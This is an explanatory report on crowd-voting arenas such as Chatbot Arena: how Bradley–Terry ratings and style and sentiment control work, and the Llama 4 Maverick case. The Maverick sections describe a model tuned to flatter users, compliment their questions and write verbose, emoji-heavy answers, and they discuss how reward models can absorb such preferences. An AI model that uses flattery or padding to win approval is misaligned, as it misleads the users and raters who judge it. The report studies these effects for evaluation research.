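# Shared preferences for long, formatted and confident AI answers in crowd voting

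## How crowd votes on AI answers are collected and used

Crowd voting ranks AI systems by popular choice. A visitor to a public website types in a question, reads answers from two unnamed language models (programs that generate text), and votes for the better one. The website, called an arena, combines the votes of many visitors into a ranking of the models. AI developers widely cite these rankings and also train new models on votes of the same kind.

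Winning answers tend to be longer than losing ones, use more bold text and lists, and sound more confident. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an arena for four days, online and at a research conference, and report in *RSI Arena* that the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. That figure alone does not show that length caused the wins, because stronger models may write longer answers. Model strength would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both length and winning and so makes length look like a cause of winning.

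Voters may favor long, formatted and confident answers because they value something about them, because they reasonably treat these features as signs of quality, or because they share a weakness for them. Which explanation is right matters for more than model rankings. Agreement among many voters does not by itself show common preferences, since a shared weakness for bold headings would produce agreement just as readily.

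### From one prompt to one vote

The best-known arena, Chatbot Arena, opened in the spring of 2023 and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor writes their own prompt, on any subject. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor then chooses one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both models until one seems better. The names appear only after the vote. Votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws new models after each vote.

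By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes in this way. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so a typical vote was based on a single exchange. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models, so the crowd is large but not a representative sample of the public.

Arena asks voters to compare answers rather than score them because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same scoring standard. Comparing is easier, but voters still judge by their own standards. The only guidance in Arena's *How It Works* is to decide which answer "best fits your needs". The site records the choice but not the reason, so a vote from someone who looked up every claim counts the same as a vote from someone who glanced at the layout.

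Some arenas filter out careless votes. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and they added test battles in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of these 102 tests. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 passed the checks, of which 1,003 favored one answer, 159 were ties and 129 were verdicts of "both are bad". Such checks can detect voters who do not read the answers, but not those who read both attentively and believe a false one.

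### From many votes to a rating

The obvious way to rank models would be to count how often each one wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out the flaw: a raw win rate takes no account of the opponents, so a model could look strong by meeting weak ones. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from the 1950s that gives each competitor a strength, β, and predicts wins from the difference in strengths:

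P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in strength into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. To find the strengths, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Clayton explains in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* that this is an ordinary logistic regression, in which each vote becomes a row of numbers with 1 for one model, −1 for its opponent and 0 for every other model. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

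Chatbot Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits players who improve, but a fixed language model does not improve, so the order of its battles should not matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that then ran the site, announced the change to Bradley–Terry for this reason and because the new method gave steadier ratings.

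Arenas still report ratings on the chess scale. They multiply β by 400/ln 10, which is about 174, and add a constant. The constant is arbitrary because only the differences between ratings are meaningful. *ArtifactArena* (2026) adds 1,000, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) adds 1,500.

Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes. The odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78, and the natural logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.575. That is the difference in β, and multiplying it by 174 puts A 100 points above B. If B also beats C in 64 of 100 votes, then C is 200 points below A, and the formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if no voter ever compared the two directly. The LMSYS table of December 2023 had gaps of about this size, with GPT-4-Turbo at 1,217, Claude-2.1 at 1,118 and PPLX-7B-Online, a small model with web search, at 1,016.

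Each model gets a single score, β, which reflects anything that helps its answers win. If voters lean towards long answers, a model that writes at length gets a higher β, unless the arena adds length and formatting to the formula as separate terms (style control). Collecting more votes reduces the margin of error but does not remove this effect. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. With that many votes, individual voters' random errors largely cancel out, but a preference that most voters share does not.

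### The same kind of choice as training data

Developers also use pairwise choices to train reward models, which score answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the same formula applies, except that the strength belongs to a single answer to a given prompt instead of to a model as a whole. In practice, a developer takes an existing language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains it on many pairs until the answers people chose tend to score higher than those they rejected.

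Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A preference that is common in the human choices can therefore pass into the reward model, and then into the language model's writing.

Arena passes some of its data on to developers, so public votes are used to train models as well as rank them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the findings. The experiment shows that training on arena data helps a model do well on arena-like prompts, but not how much of the gain came from better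 content, from presentation, or from familiarity with the kind of thing arena visitors ask.

### Style and substance

To test whether voters reward presentation, researchers have to separate it from substance. Substance is the content of an answer, including whether it is correct, relevant and complete. Style features are measurable properties of its presentation, such as length, bold text, lists, headers and emoji. Assertiveness, or how confident the wording is, is also part of presentation, whether or not the answer is correct.

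In real votes, the effects of an answer's style and content are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on AI answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was longer, more cautious and correct. Nobody can tell from that vote alone which of these properties decided it.

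Where to draw the line between style and substance is also partly a choice. Formatting such as a numbered list can make installation instructions more useful, because readers can keep their place more easily than in a paragraph. Length is even harder to classify, because extra words usually add content. In the arena of Huang and colleagues, one model's median answer grew from 61 tokens (fragments of words) to 508 after further training. Its gap to a reference model from NVIDIA shrank from 207 points to 35, even after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The longer answers may have contained more of what people needed, or the adjustment may have been too weak to remove the whole effect of length. Confidence can also be both style and substance, since "this is safe" and "this is probably safe" differ in tone and make different claims.

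Researchers have to decide whether to count a list as content or decoration. Counting every list as decoration will understate how much good presentation helps readers, while treating them all as content will hide any influence lists have on people who gain nothing from them.

### What agreement can show

Inter-rater agreement is how often different people judging the same pair of answers make the same choice. An arena can hardly measure it from ordinary votes, because most pairs come from a new prompt and have only one voter. Chiang and colleagues therefore took 160 random battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models, and asked graduate students to judge them again without seeing the models' names. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. The original voters agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the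 student and the opposing model. Two students agreed with each other in 90% of cases for one opponent and 79% for the other.

Percentages like these look better than they are, since two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With a coin toss as the benchmark, 73% agreement gives (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

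The choice of benchmark for agreement makes a large difference, though. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of the battles according to the original voters and in 89.4% according to one of the students. Two judges who favoured GPT-4-Turbo at those rates, but chose their exceptions at random, would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The voters and that student agreed 72.8% of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero. The same calculation gives kappa values from about 0.2 to 0.4 for the other three comparisons between voters and students. These figures are rough because they assume there were no ties in the published win rates. Even so, they suggest that much of the agreement came from a shared view that GPT-4-Turbo was the better model, and less from agreement about which answers were the exceptions.

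High agreement on either benchmark is evidence that the votes are reliable, meaning that different people applying the procedure get the same result. Agreement cannot establish whether the votes are valid, that is, whether they measure what they were meant to measure. Examiners who all give higher marks to neat handwriting will agree closely, and a student who knows this can gain marks by writing more neatly. Similarly, if every voter always picked the longer answer, kappa would be 1 and the votes would reliably measure length.

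Whether votes are valid depends on what they are used to measure. Almost by definition, they measure what people like at the moment of choosing. But agreement among voters who did not check the answers is weak evidence of which answer is more accurate, or which one people would choose after checking. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between crowd–student and student–student agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

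Two careful people may disagree because they want different things, so low agreement is not always a measurement fault. Chiang and colleagues traced most of the disagreement between their students to prompts with no single right answer. But as Liu and colleagues note, the standard reward model's formula assumes that everyone who supplied a choice shares the same underlying preference.

### Three explanations for a common preference

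If most people consistently favour longer, more formatted and more confident answers, they may value the style itself. A reader in a hurry may want headings to help find the right passage, and a beginner may want the extra explanation that makes an answer long.

Voters may treat style as a sign of quality rather than value it for its own sake. Someone who cannot judge an answer about tax law might reason that a model that lists seven conditions probably knows more than one that gives two lines. This inference is reasonable as long as longer answers tend to be better.

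The style of an answer may sway raters in ways they would not endorse. For example, a confident tone can lead them to believe a false claim, or neat formatting can make an answer seem thorough when it says little. Such an influence is a shared bias when it affects most raters and they would reject it if they knew about it or had checked the answers.

All of these can affect one person, perhaps within a single vote. Each leads to the same choice and the same agreement between voters, so collecting more ordinary votes will not distinguish them.

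## Style control on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's rankings puzzled some of its users in the summer of 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and Grok-2-mini, a small xAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model. GPT-4o-mini ranked one place above the August version of the full-size GPT-4o, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was only sixteenth. The site's operator, LMSYS, responded that August with *Does style matter?*, which begins by asking why GPT-4o-mini did so well and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise.

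The leaderboard's developers suspected that voters were rewarding presentation, which an ordinary rating combines with substance. They introduced style control to try to estimate the two effects separately.

### Adding style to the rating formula

The method starts by measuring each answer's length in tokens and counting its headers, pieces of bold text and list items. The formatting is easy to count because models write it in Markdown, a markup language that marks headers, bold text and lists with ordinary keyboard symbols.

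For each feature, the operators then compare the two answers in a battle. If A has a count of *a* and B has a count of *b*, the relative difference is

d = (a − b) / (a + b)

They divide by the sum because the same gap can be trivial between long answers and large between short ones. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, d is only 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, d is 0.33. An answer twice as long as its rival always gets 0.33.

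The formula suits length better than formatting, because every answer has some length but many have no headers. One header against none gives d = 1, the largest possible value, and so do twenty headers against none. In many battles, the header feature therefore records which answer has headers but not how many. If neither answer has any, the formula gives 0/0, and it is sensible to treat the difference as zero.

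The operators then standardise each feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation, the typical size of the difference across all battles. This lets readers compare the coefficients for length and bold text.

Finally, they add the four standardised differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here z₁ to z₄ are the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ₁ to γ₄ are the style coefficients. LMSYS write this more compactly as σ(Xβ + Zγ), where X encodes which two models met and Z contains the style differences between their answers. A single logistic regression estimates all the β and γ values. When the two answers have the same style, every z is zero and the prediction depends only on the model strengths. In this sense, the new β values describe models "as if" they had presented their answers alike.

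The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength, even though some models nearly always write more than others, largely because length gaps vary between prompts. Suppose two models meet in thousands of battles, and one usually writes longer answers. In some battles its answer is much longer than its opponent's, and in others the two are about equal. If it wins more often when the gap is large, the length coefficient is positive. The regression then applies that coefficient to the model's habitual extra length and lowers its rating.

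Each model has its own strength coefficient, β, so a positive length coefficient cannot come merely from stronger models writing longer answers. It can still come from something that makes a particular answer both longer and better.

### From token counts to rating points

LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249. For example, if one answer has 650 tokens and the other has 350, their relative difference is (650 − 350) / (650 + 350), or 0.30. If the standard deviation of these differences across all battles were also 0.30, the pair would differ by one unit, and length would add 0.249 to the longer answer's side of the formula.

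The exponential of 0.249 is 1.28, so the longer of two otherwise equal answers has 1.28 to 1 odds of winning, or a 56% chance. On the site's rating scale, where one unit of β is about 174 points, this advantage is 43 points.

| Tokens in the two answers | Relative difference | Standardised (assuming an SD of 0.30) | Win probability for the longer answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 50.4% |
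| 650 and 350 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 57% |

A 56% chance is a modest advantage in a single vote. It is also much smaller than the 72% in Huang and colleagues' arena, though that figure comes from another site and year and is not adjusted for model strength. But a ranking combines thousands of votes, and a model whose answers are consistently one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would gain about 43 points in the ordinary ranking. In August 2024, that was enough to pass many competitors.

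### Length counted for more than formatting

The operators fitted the model three times, with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone. They obtained these coefficients:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

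When the regression includes length and all three formatting features, a one-standard-deviation increase in length is worth 43 rating points, compared with about 5 for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that the effects of Markdown were "second order".

Formatting can look more important than it is when the regression leaves out length. Without length, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, and the coefficient for bold text triples. Answers with lists and bold text tend to be long, so these coefficients then include some of the effect of length. Leaving out formatting raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

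Still, voters may care about formatting more than these numbers suggest. Token counts measure length precisely, but the formatting features are cruder, and a regression generally understates the effect of a poorly measured variable. The coefficients are also averages over every kind of prompt. Headers might help in a travel plan and annoy someone who asked for a poem, and the average could be close to zero even if voters cared in both cases. The table also has no margins of error, so the order of headers, lists and bold text may not mean much.

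### How the rankings changed

Style control moved the small models down and the Claude models up. The table gives the overall ranks of eight well-known models before the adjustment and after each version of it. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
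| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

With style controlled, Grok-2-mini fell twelve places and GPT-4o-mini fell five, while Claude 3 Opus rose six, roughly as the puzzled users would have expected. The top of the leaderboard changed less, and the current ChatGPT version of GPT-4o stayed first under every version of the control.

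LMSYS listed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank with both controls was sixth, the same as without them. It rose only from fourth to third on "hard prompts", a subset of more demanding requests. On the same subset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to thirteenth.

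Length has by far the largest coefficient, yet controlling for formatting alone lifts Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone lifts it only two. GPT-4o-mini also falls further with the formatting control than with the length control.

One reason is that the formatting-only version also corrects partly for length, because its coefficients have absorbed some of the effect of length, as the comparison above suggests. The other is that a model's rating changes by the coefficient multiplied by how unusual the model's style is. A model with answers of average length and almost no formatting would gain little from a large length coefficient and more from a small formatting one.

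Ranks also exaggerate small changes wherever many models have similar ratings. With all four features in the formula, a model one standard deviation below its opponents on lists, headers and bold text together would gain about 13 points from the formatting terms. In a crowded part of the table, that can move it up several places. The pattern differs on hard prompts, where Grok-2-mini fell to twelfth when the operators controlled for length but only to eighth when they controlled for formatting, so neither kind of style accounts for all the movement.

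### Why the adjustment is not a test of bias

LMSYS acknowledged that its data are observational. It recorded answers as the models wrote them and did not lengthen any answer while holding the rest of it constant. Length may therefore be correlated with quality in ways that the regression cannot account for, and LMSYS did not claim to have measured how much length itself sways voters.

LMSYS give the example of a reasoning question. A model that writes out its steps produces a longer answer and is also more likely to reach the right result. If voters choose the answer because it is right, the regression still attributes part of the win to length. Refusals could create the same problem if one model declines a request in two lines, the other fulfils it in a page, and the voter picks the longer answer because it does what they asked. LMSYS mention that words typical of refusals could be added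 as a feature, but their first version did not include it.

In both cases the length coefficient overstates the effect of length itself, so the adjustment subtracts too much. If half of the 0.249 came from better content in longer answers, a model that wrote one standard deviation more than its opponents would lose 43 points, about 22 of which it had earned through better content. Claude's rise and GPT-4o-mini's fall would then both be partly artefacts of the correction.

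The error could also be in the opposite direction. Models may ramble when they do not know the answer. If so, longer answers would sometimes have worse content, and voters would have to like length even more than the coefficient suggests to produce the same votes. The regression cannot show which error is larger.

The adjusted rating still partly reflects style. Whatever the four features miss stays in β, including a friendly tone, humor and confident wording. Arena later published an extension, sentiment control, which also adjusts for the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

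Better statistics would not settle what counts as a confounder, which LMSYS concede is partly a matter of interpretation. Style control subtracts the effect of extra length even when that length makes an answer more useful to the reader, so a large coefficient is not by itself evidence of a shared bias.

### The randomised trials

The operators could settle some of this with an experiment that takes a single answer and decides at random whether a voter sees it with headers and bold text or as plain paragraphs. Both versions would contain the same reasoning, so better reasoning could not explain a difference in win rates. Length is harder to randomise because a shorter version usually leaves something out, but a trial could at least compare an answer with a padded copy that adds no information.

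In 2024 the operators said they were looking forward to running randomised trials on length, Markdown and other features, but they do not appear to have published one. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), the copy of the post on the site's current blog, still describes the trials as future work. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists many changes of method but no trial of style. The operators may have run one privately.

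From March 2026, Arena turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found two new biases in the resulting votes. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, as it had for length and formatting.

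Using the same statistical technique to remove the effect of length is harder to justify than using it to remove position bias, because being longer can make an answer more helpful, while appearing on the left does not.

### How style control became the default

Style control was at first an optional view beside the ordinary ranking, and it seems to have still been one in early 2025. A copy of the leaderboard from that time on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is sorted by ordinary rank and lists the style-controlled rank in a second column. A preview of xAI's Grok-3 tied for first in the ordinary ranking and was third with style control.

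By August 2025, style control had evidently become the default for chat. On August 26, Arena announced that its leaderboard for models with web search would use the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking by default, because style had different effects there than in everyday chat and the operators wanted to study them first. This exception makes sense only if chat already used style control by default, so the switch probably came between early 2025 and that August. The changelog has no later entry returning the search leaderboard to style control.

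The order of older models on the current leaderboard also suggests that the site shows style-controlled ratings. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on about 9.2 million votes. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was 236th, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 239th, Grok-2 at 250th, Llama 3.1 405B at 252nd, GPT-4 Turbo at 264th, Claude 3 Opus at 268th, GPT-4o-mini at 277th and Grok-2-mini at 287th. The order of these eight models exactly matches the 2024 ranking with both controls. In the ranking without control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were ahead of both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. A few other models that were close together in 2024 have since swapped places, and two years of additional votes could have changed the order for other reasons, but such a match would be unlikely if the site showed uncontrolled ratings.

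Arena publishes the history of its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It publishes only one version of its rankings for web development, images and video. This is unsurprising for images and video, since token counts and Markdown headers have no obvious meaning there.

The basic method is still much the same. LMArena, as the site was called in 2025, released its leaderboard code as a public package, Arena-Rank, which includes the style features as extra terms in a Bradley–Terry model. Anyone with the vote data can therefore refit the ranking with other features or with none. Other parts of the calculation have changed. Since July 2025, for example, the site has given a battle less weight the more often its two models are paired, so that long-established models do not dominate the result.

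LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from April to July 2025 and found the style coefficients "fairly stable" over that period, though it charted them without listing the values. In late May, the site began to let people continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both receive the answer that won the previous round. About 30% of the votes came from these later rounds. Models often imitate the text in front of them, so two models that have just read the same answer may write in more similar styles than they otherwise would. If so, style would decide fewer of these votes even if voters cared about it as much as before.

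Small style effects can still matter at the top, where the ratings are close. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. With that 34-point gap, the leader would win about 55% of its battles against the fifteenth model. LMArena introduced a "rank spread" beside each rank to show this uncertainty, and in a snapshot by Arena from the same month, the fifteenth model could plausibly be anywhere from 7th to 33rd. At the 2024 coefficient, one standard deviation of length corresponded to 43 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place. Whether turning off style control would reorder today's leaders depends on how much they differ in length and whether voters still respond to length as they did in 2024.

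## Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena in April 2025

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement cited a rating of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, which put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the version Meta had submitted to Chatbot Arena was different from the one it released. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), it was an "experimental chat version" that Meta's small print described as "optimized for conversationality".

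Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that people who tried the released version soon noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site. LMArena, which runs the site, responded in a statement that the blogger and AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, said it would rank the released version separately, and promised to update its policies.

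The released version was 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models in that part of the table had nearly the same rating, so the gap of thirty places was smaller than it sounds.

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the Llama 4 models on test questions. He said people were seeing uneven quality because services had not yet set the models up properly.

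### How the two versions wrote

Because the battles had been published, researchers could compare the two versions even after the experimental one was no longer available. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the released version the prompts from those battles and paired each new answer with the experimental version's original one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits.

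The researchers report a "strength" for each trait, which is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs where the judge picked one answer. Because they set chance agreement at one half, strength equals the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait minus the share in which the released version did.

| Trait | Strength (experimental minus released) |
|---|---:|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
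| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| Friendlier | 0.92 |
| More casual | 0.83 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs and complimented the user more in at least 92%. Differences this consistent are unusual even between models from different companies. When Findeis and colleagues compared ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores for both enthusiasm (0.36) and compliments (0.55).

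These scores measure how often the versions differed, not by how much. An answer 10% longer and one ten times longer would count the same. The judge was a language model, but the researchers found that its labels agreed well with those of two of the authors. Emoji use was one of the 40 traits but not among the ten largest differences, perhaps because many answers had no emojis. The Decoder, however, found frequent emojis in the published battles, along with longer and more heavily formatted answers.

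### Sentiment control

Style control, which adjusts ratings for length, headers, lists and bold text, could not account for compliments or enthusiasm. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emoji and emotional tone. LMArena counted the emoji in each answer and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. LMArena told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was cheerful or grim.

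One example of a very positive answer calls a question about an actor's dog "very specific and delightful", then tells a long story about James Dean with emoji. The very negative example replies bluntly that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. The labels describe only an answer's tone, not whether it is correct.

The operators fitted the Bradley–Terry model once with all the features and once with only emoji and tone:

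| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length again had by far the largest coefficient, about eight times that of a very positive tone. If the operators standardised the features as they had in 2024, one standard deviation of length was worth about 41 rating points, and one standard deviation of very positive tone was worth about 5. A model that used a very positive tone in nearly every answer could differ from its opponents by well over one standard deviation, so it might gain more than 5 points from its tone.

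Emoji made almost no difference once the formula included tone, which suggests that adding emoji to an otherwise neutral answer doesn't win many votes. Voters may still have responded to emoji, because if the classifier used them as a sign of a cheerful tone, the tone coefficients would include part of their effect.

Cheerfulness looks far more powerful in the raw votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But those figures are not adjusted for length or model strength, and adding length and formatting to the regression reduces the coefficient for a very positive tone by about a third. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which a simple preference for cheerfulness would not predict. Some of them may have won because, like the reply about Egypt, they bluntly corrected a false assumption.

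When the analysis controlled for all the features, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena acknowledged that the analysis was observational and that a positive tone might be correlated with better answers.

### How much presentation explains

According to The Decoder, the original style control moved the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth, with 1,307 points. If length and formatting had been its only advantage over the released version, and the control had removed that advantage completely, it should have fallen much further. The change in rank is more informative than the 110-point drop, which doesn't measure how much its style helped because the constant added to each set of ratings is arbitrary and the other models' ratings changed too.

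The control may have removed too little of the effect of style. It did not account for friendliness or compliments, and its crude formatting measures would have under-corrected a model that formatted its answers very heavily. Its coefficients were also averages over all models, and voters may have responded differently to a style this extreme.

The experimental version may also have given better answers. Training a model for conversation can change how well it interprets a request and what it includes in its answer, as well as how cheerful it sounds. Findeis and colleagues tested 40 traits, including factual correctness, which was not among the ten with the lowest scores. The highest of those ten scores was 0.01, so their judge must have rated the experimental version as more correct slightly more often than the reverse. This is weak evidence, because a language model may also mistake a longer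 answer for a more accurate one.

In *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a writer for the technology site Beebom says he read the published battles and was baffled that voters consistently preferred answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose". He gives no count of the errors, so this is one reader's judgement. An expert check of the same battles could show how often voters chose the less accurate answer.

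Even that would not isolate the effect of style, because no voter in those battles chose between the two Mavericks. The experimental version faced other companies' models, and the released version joined the site later. If Al-Dahle was right about early technical problems, the released version's initial rank may also have been too low.

Llama 4 Maverick's long, flattering answers, with their exclamation marks, did not put off enough voters to keep it out of second place in blind voting. These votes do not show whether that style was the reason it ranked so high.

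### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that April, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested many more versions. They identified 27 private Meta models before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including the site's leaderboard for models that handle images, from battles they collected on the site between January and March 2025. They argued that a company could raise its rating by testing many variants and publishing only the best result.

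Choosing the highest-rated of many variants raises a company's rating even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the model's true strength plus some random error, so the highest of many is likely to be too high. If the variants also differ in strength, the company gains further by finding the strongest. Singh and colleagues simulated both effects, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from only 10 in another.

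LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the gain from testing 27 variants, the number Meta tested.

| Estimate | Variants | Votes | Gain in points |
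|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Singh and colleagues, simulation | 20 | – | about 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, section summary | 10 | – | about 100 |
| LMArena | 50 | 3,000 | about 11 |
| Messing | 27 | 163 per model | 45 |
| Messing, projected | 27 | 3,464 | 10 |

The smaller estimates are about what luck alone would produce. A rating based on *n* votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of roughly 348/√*n* points, or about 6 points for 3,000 votes. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would on average be rated about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. The same calculation for 27 models gives 54 points at 163 votes and 12 points at 3,464 votes, close to Messing's figures.

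The larger estimates require variants whose true win rates differ. The ratings need a standard deviation of about 27 points for the best of 20 variants to stand 50 points above the average, and about 65 points for the best of 10 to stand 100 points above it. Nobody has published the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so it is unknown how widely they varied or whether the experimental Maverick was the best of them.

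Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the site itself. Two identical copies of one of Cohere's models received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The margins for the other pair overlap slightly too. LMArena also disputed the experiment in which training on arena data doubled a model's win rate, because it used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model rather than by human voters.

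Chatbot Arena's operators denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for and that they published scores only for publicly released models. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this did not address the main complaint, since a company could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. The experimental Maverick also does not fit the publication policy neatly, because it had a public rating but differed from the downloadable model.

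LMArena announced plans to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, and to mark which models it had retired from battles. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after release.

Collecting new votes on a model corrects for luck in its earlier score, but not for a preference that most voters share. A variant can gain by writing longer and more cheerful answers, although LMArena argued that any sizeable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". If Meta's variants differed mainly in style, testing 27 of them would have shown the company which style voters liked best, and the winner would have kept that advantage however many new votes it received.

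## Other arenas: France's Compar:IA and Scale's Showdown

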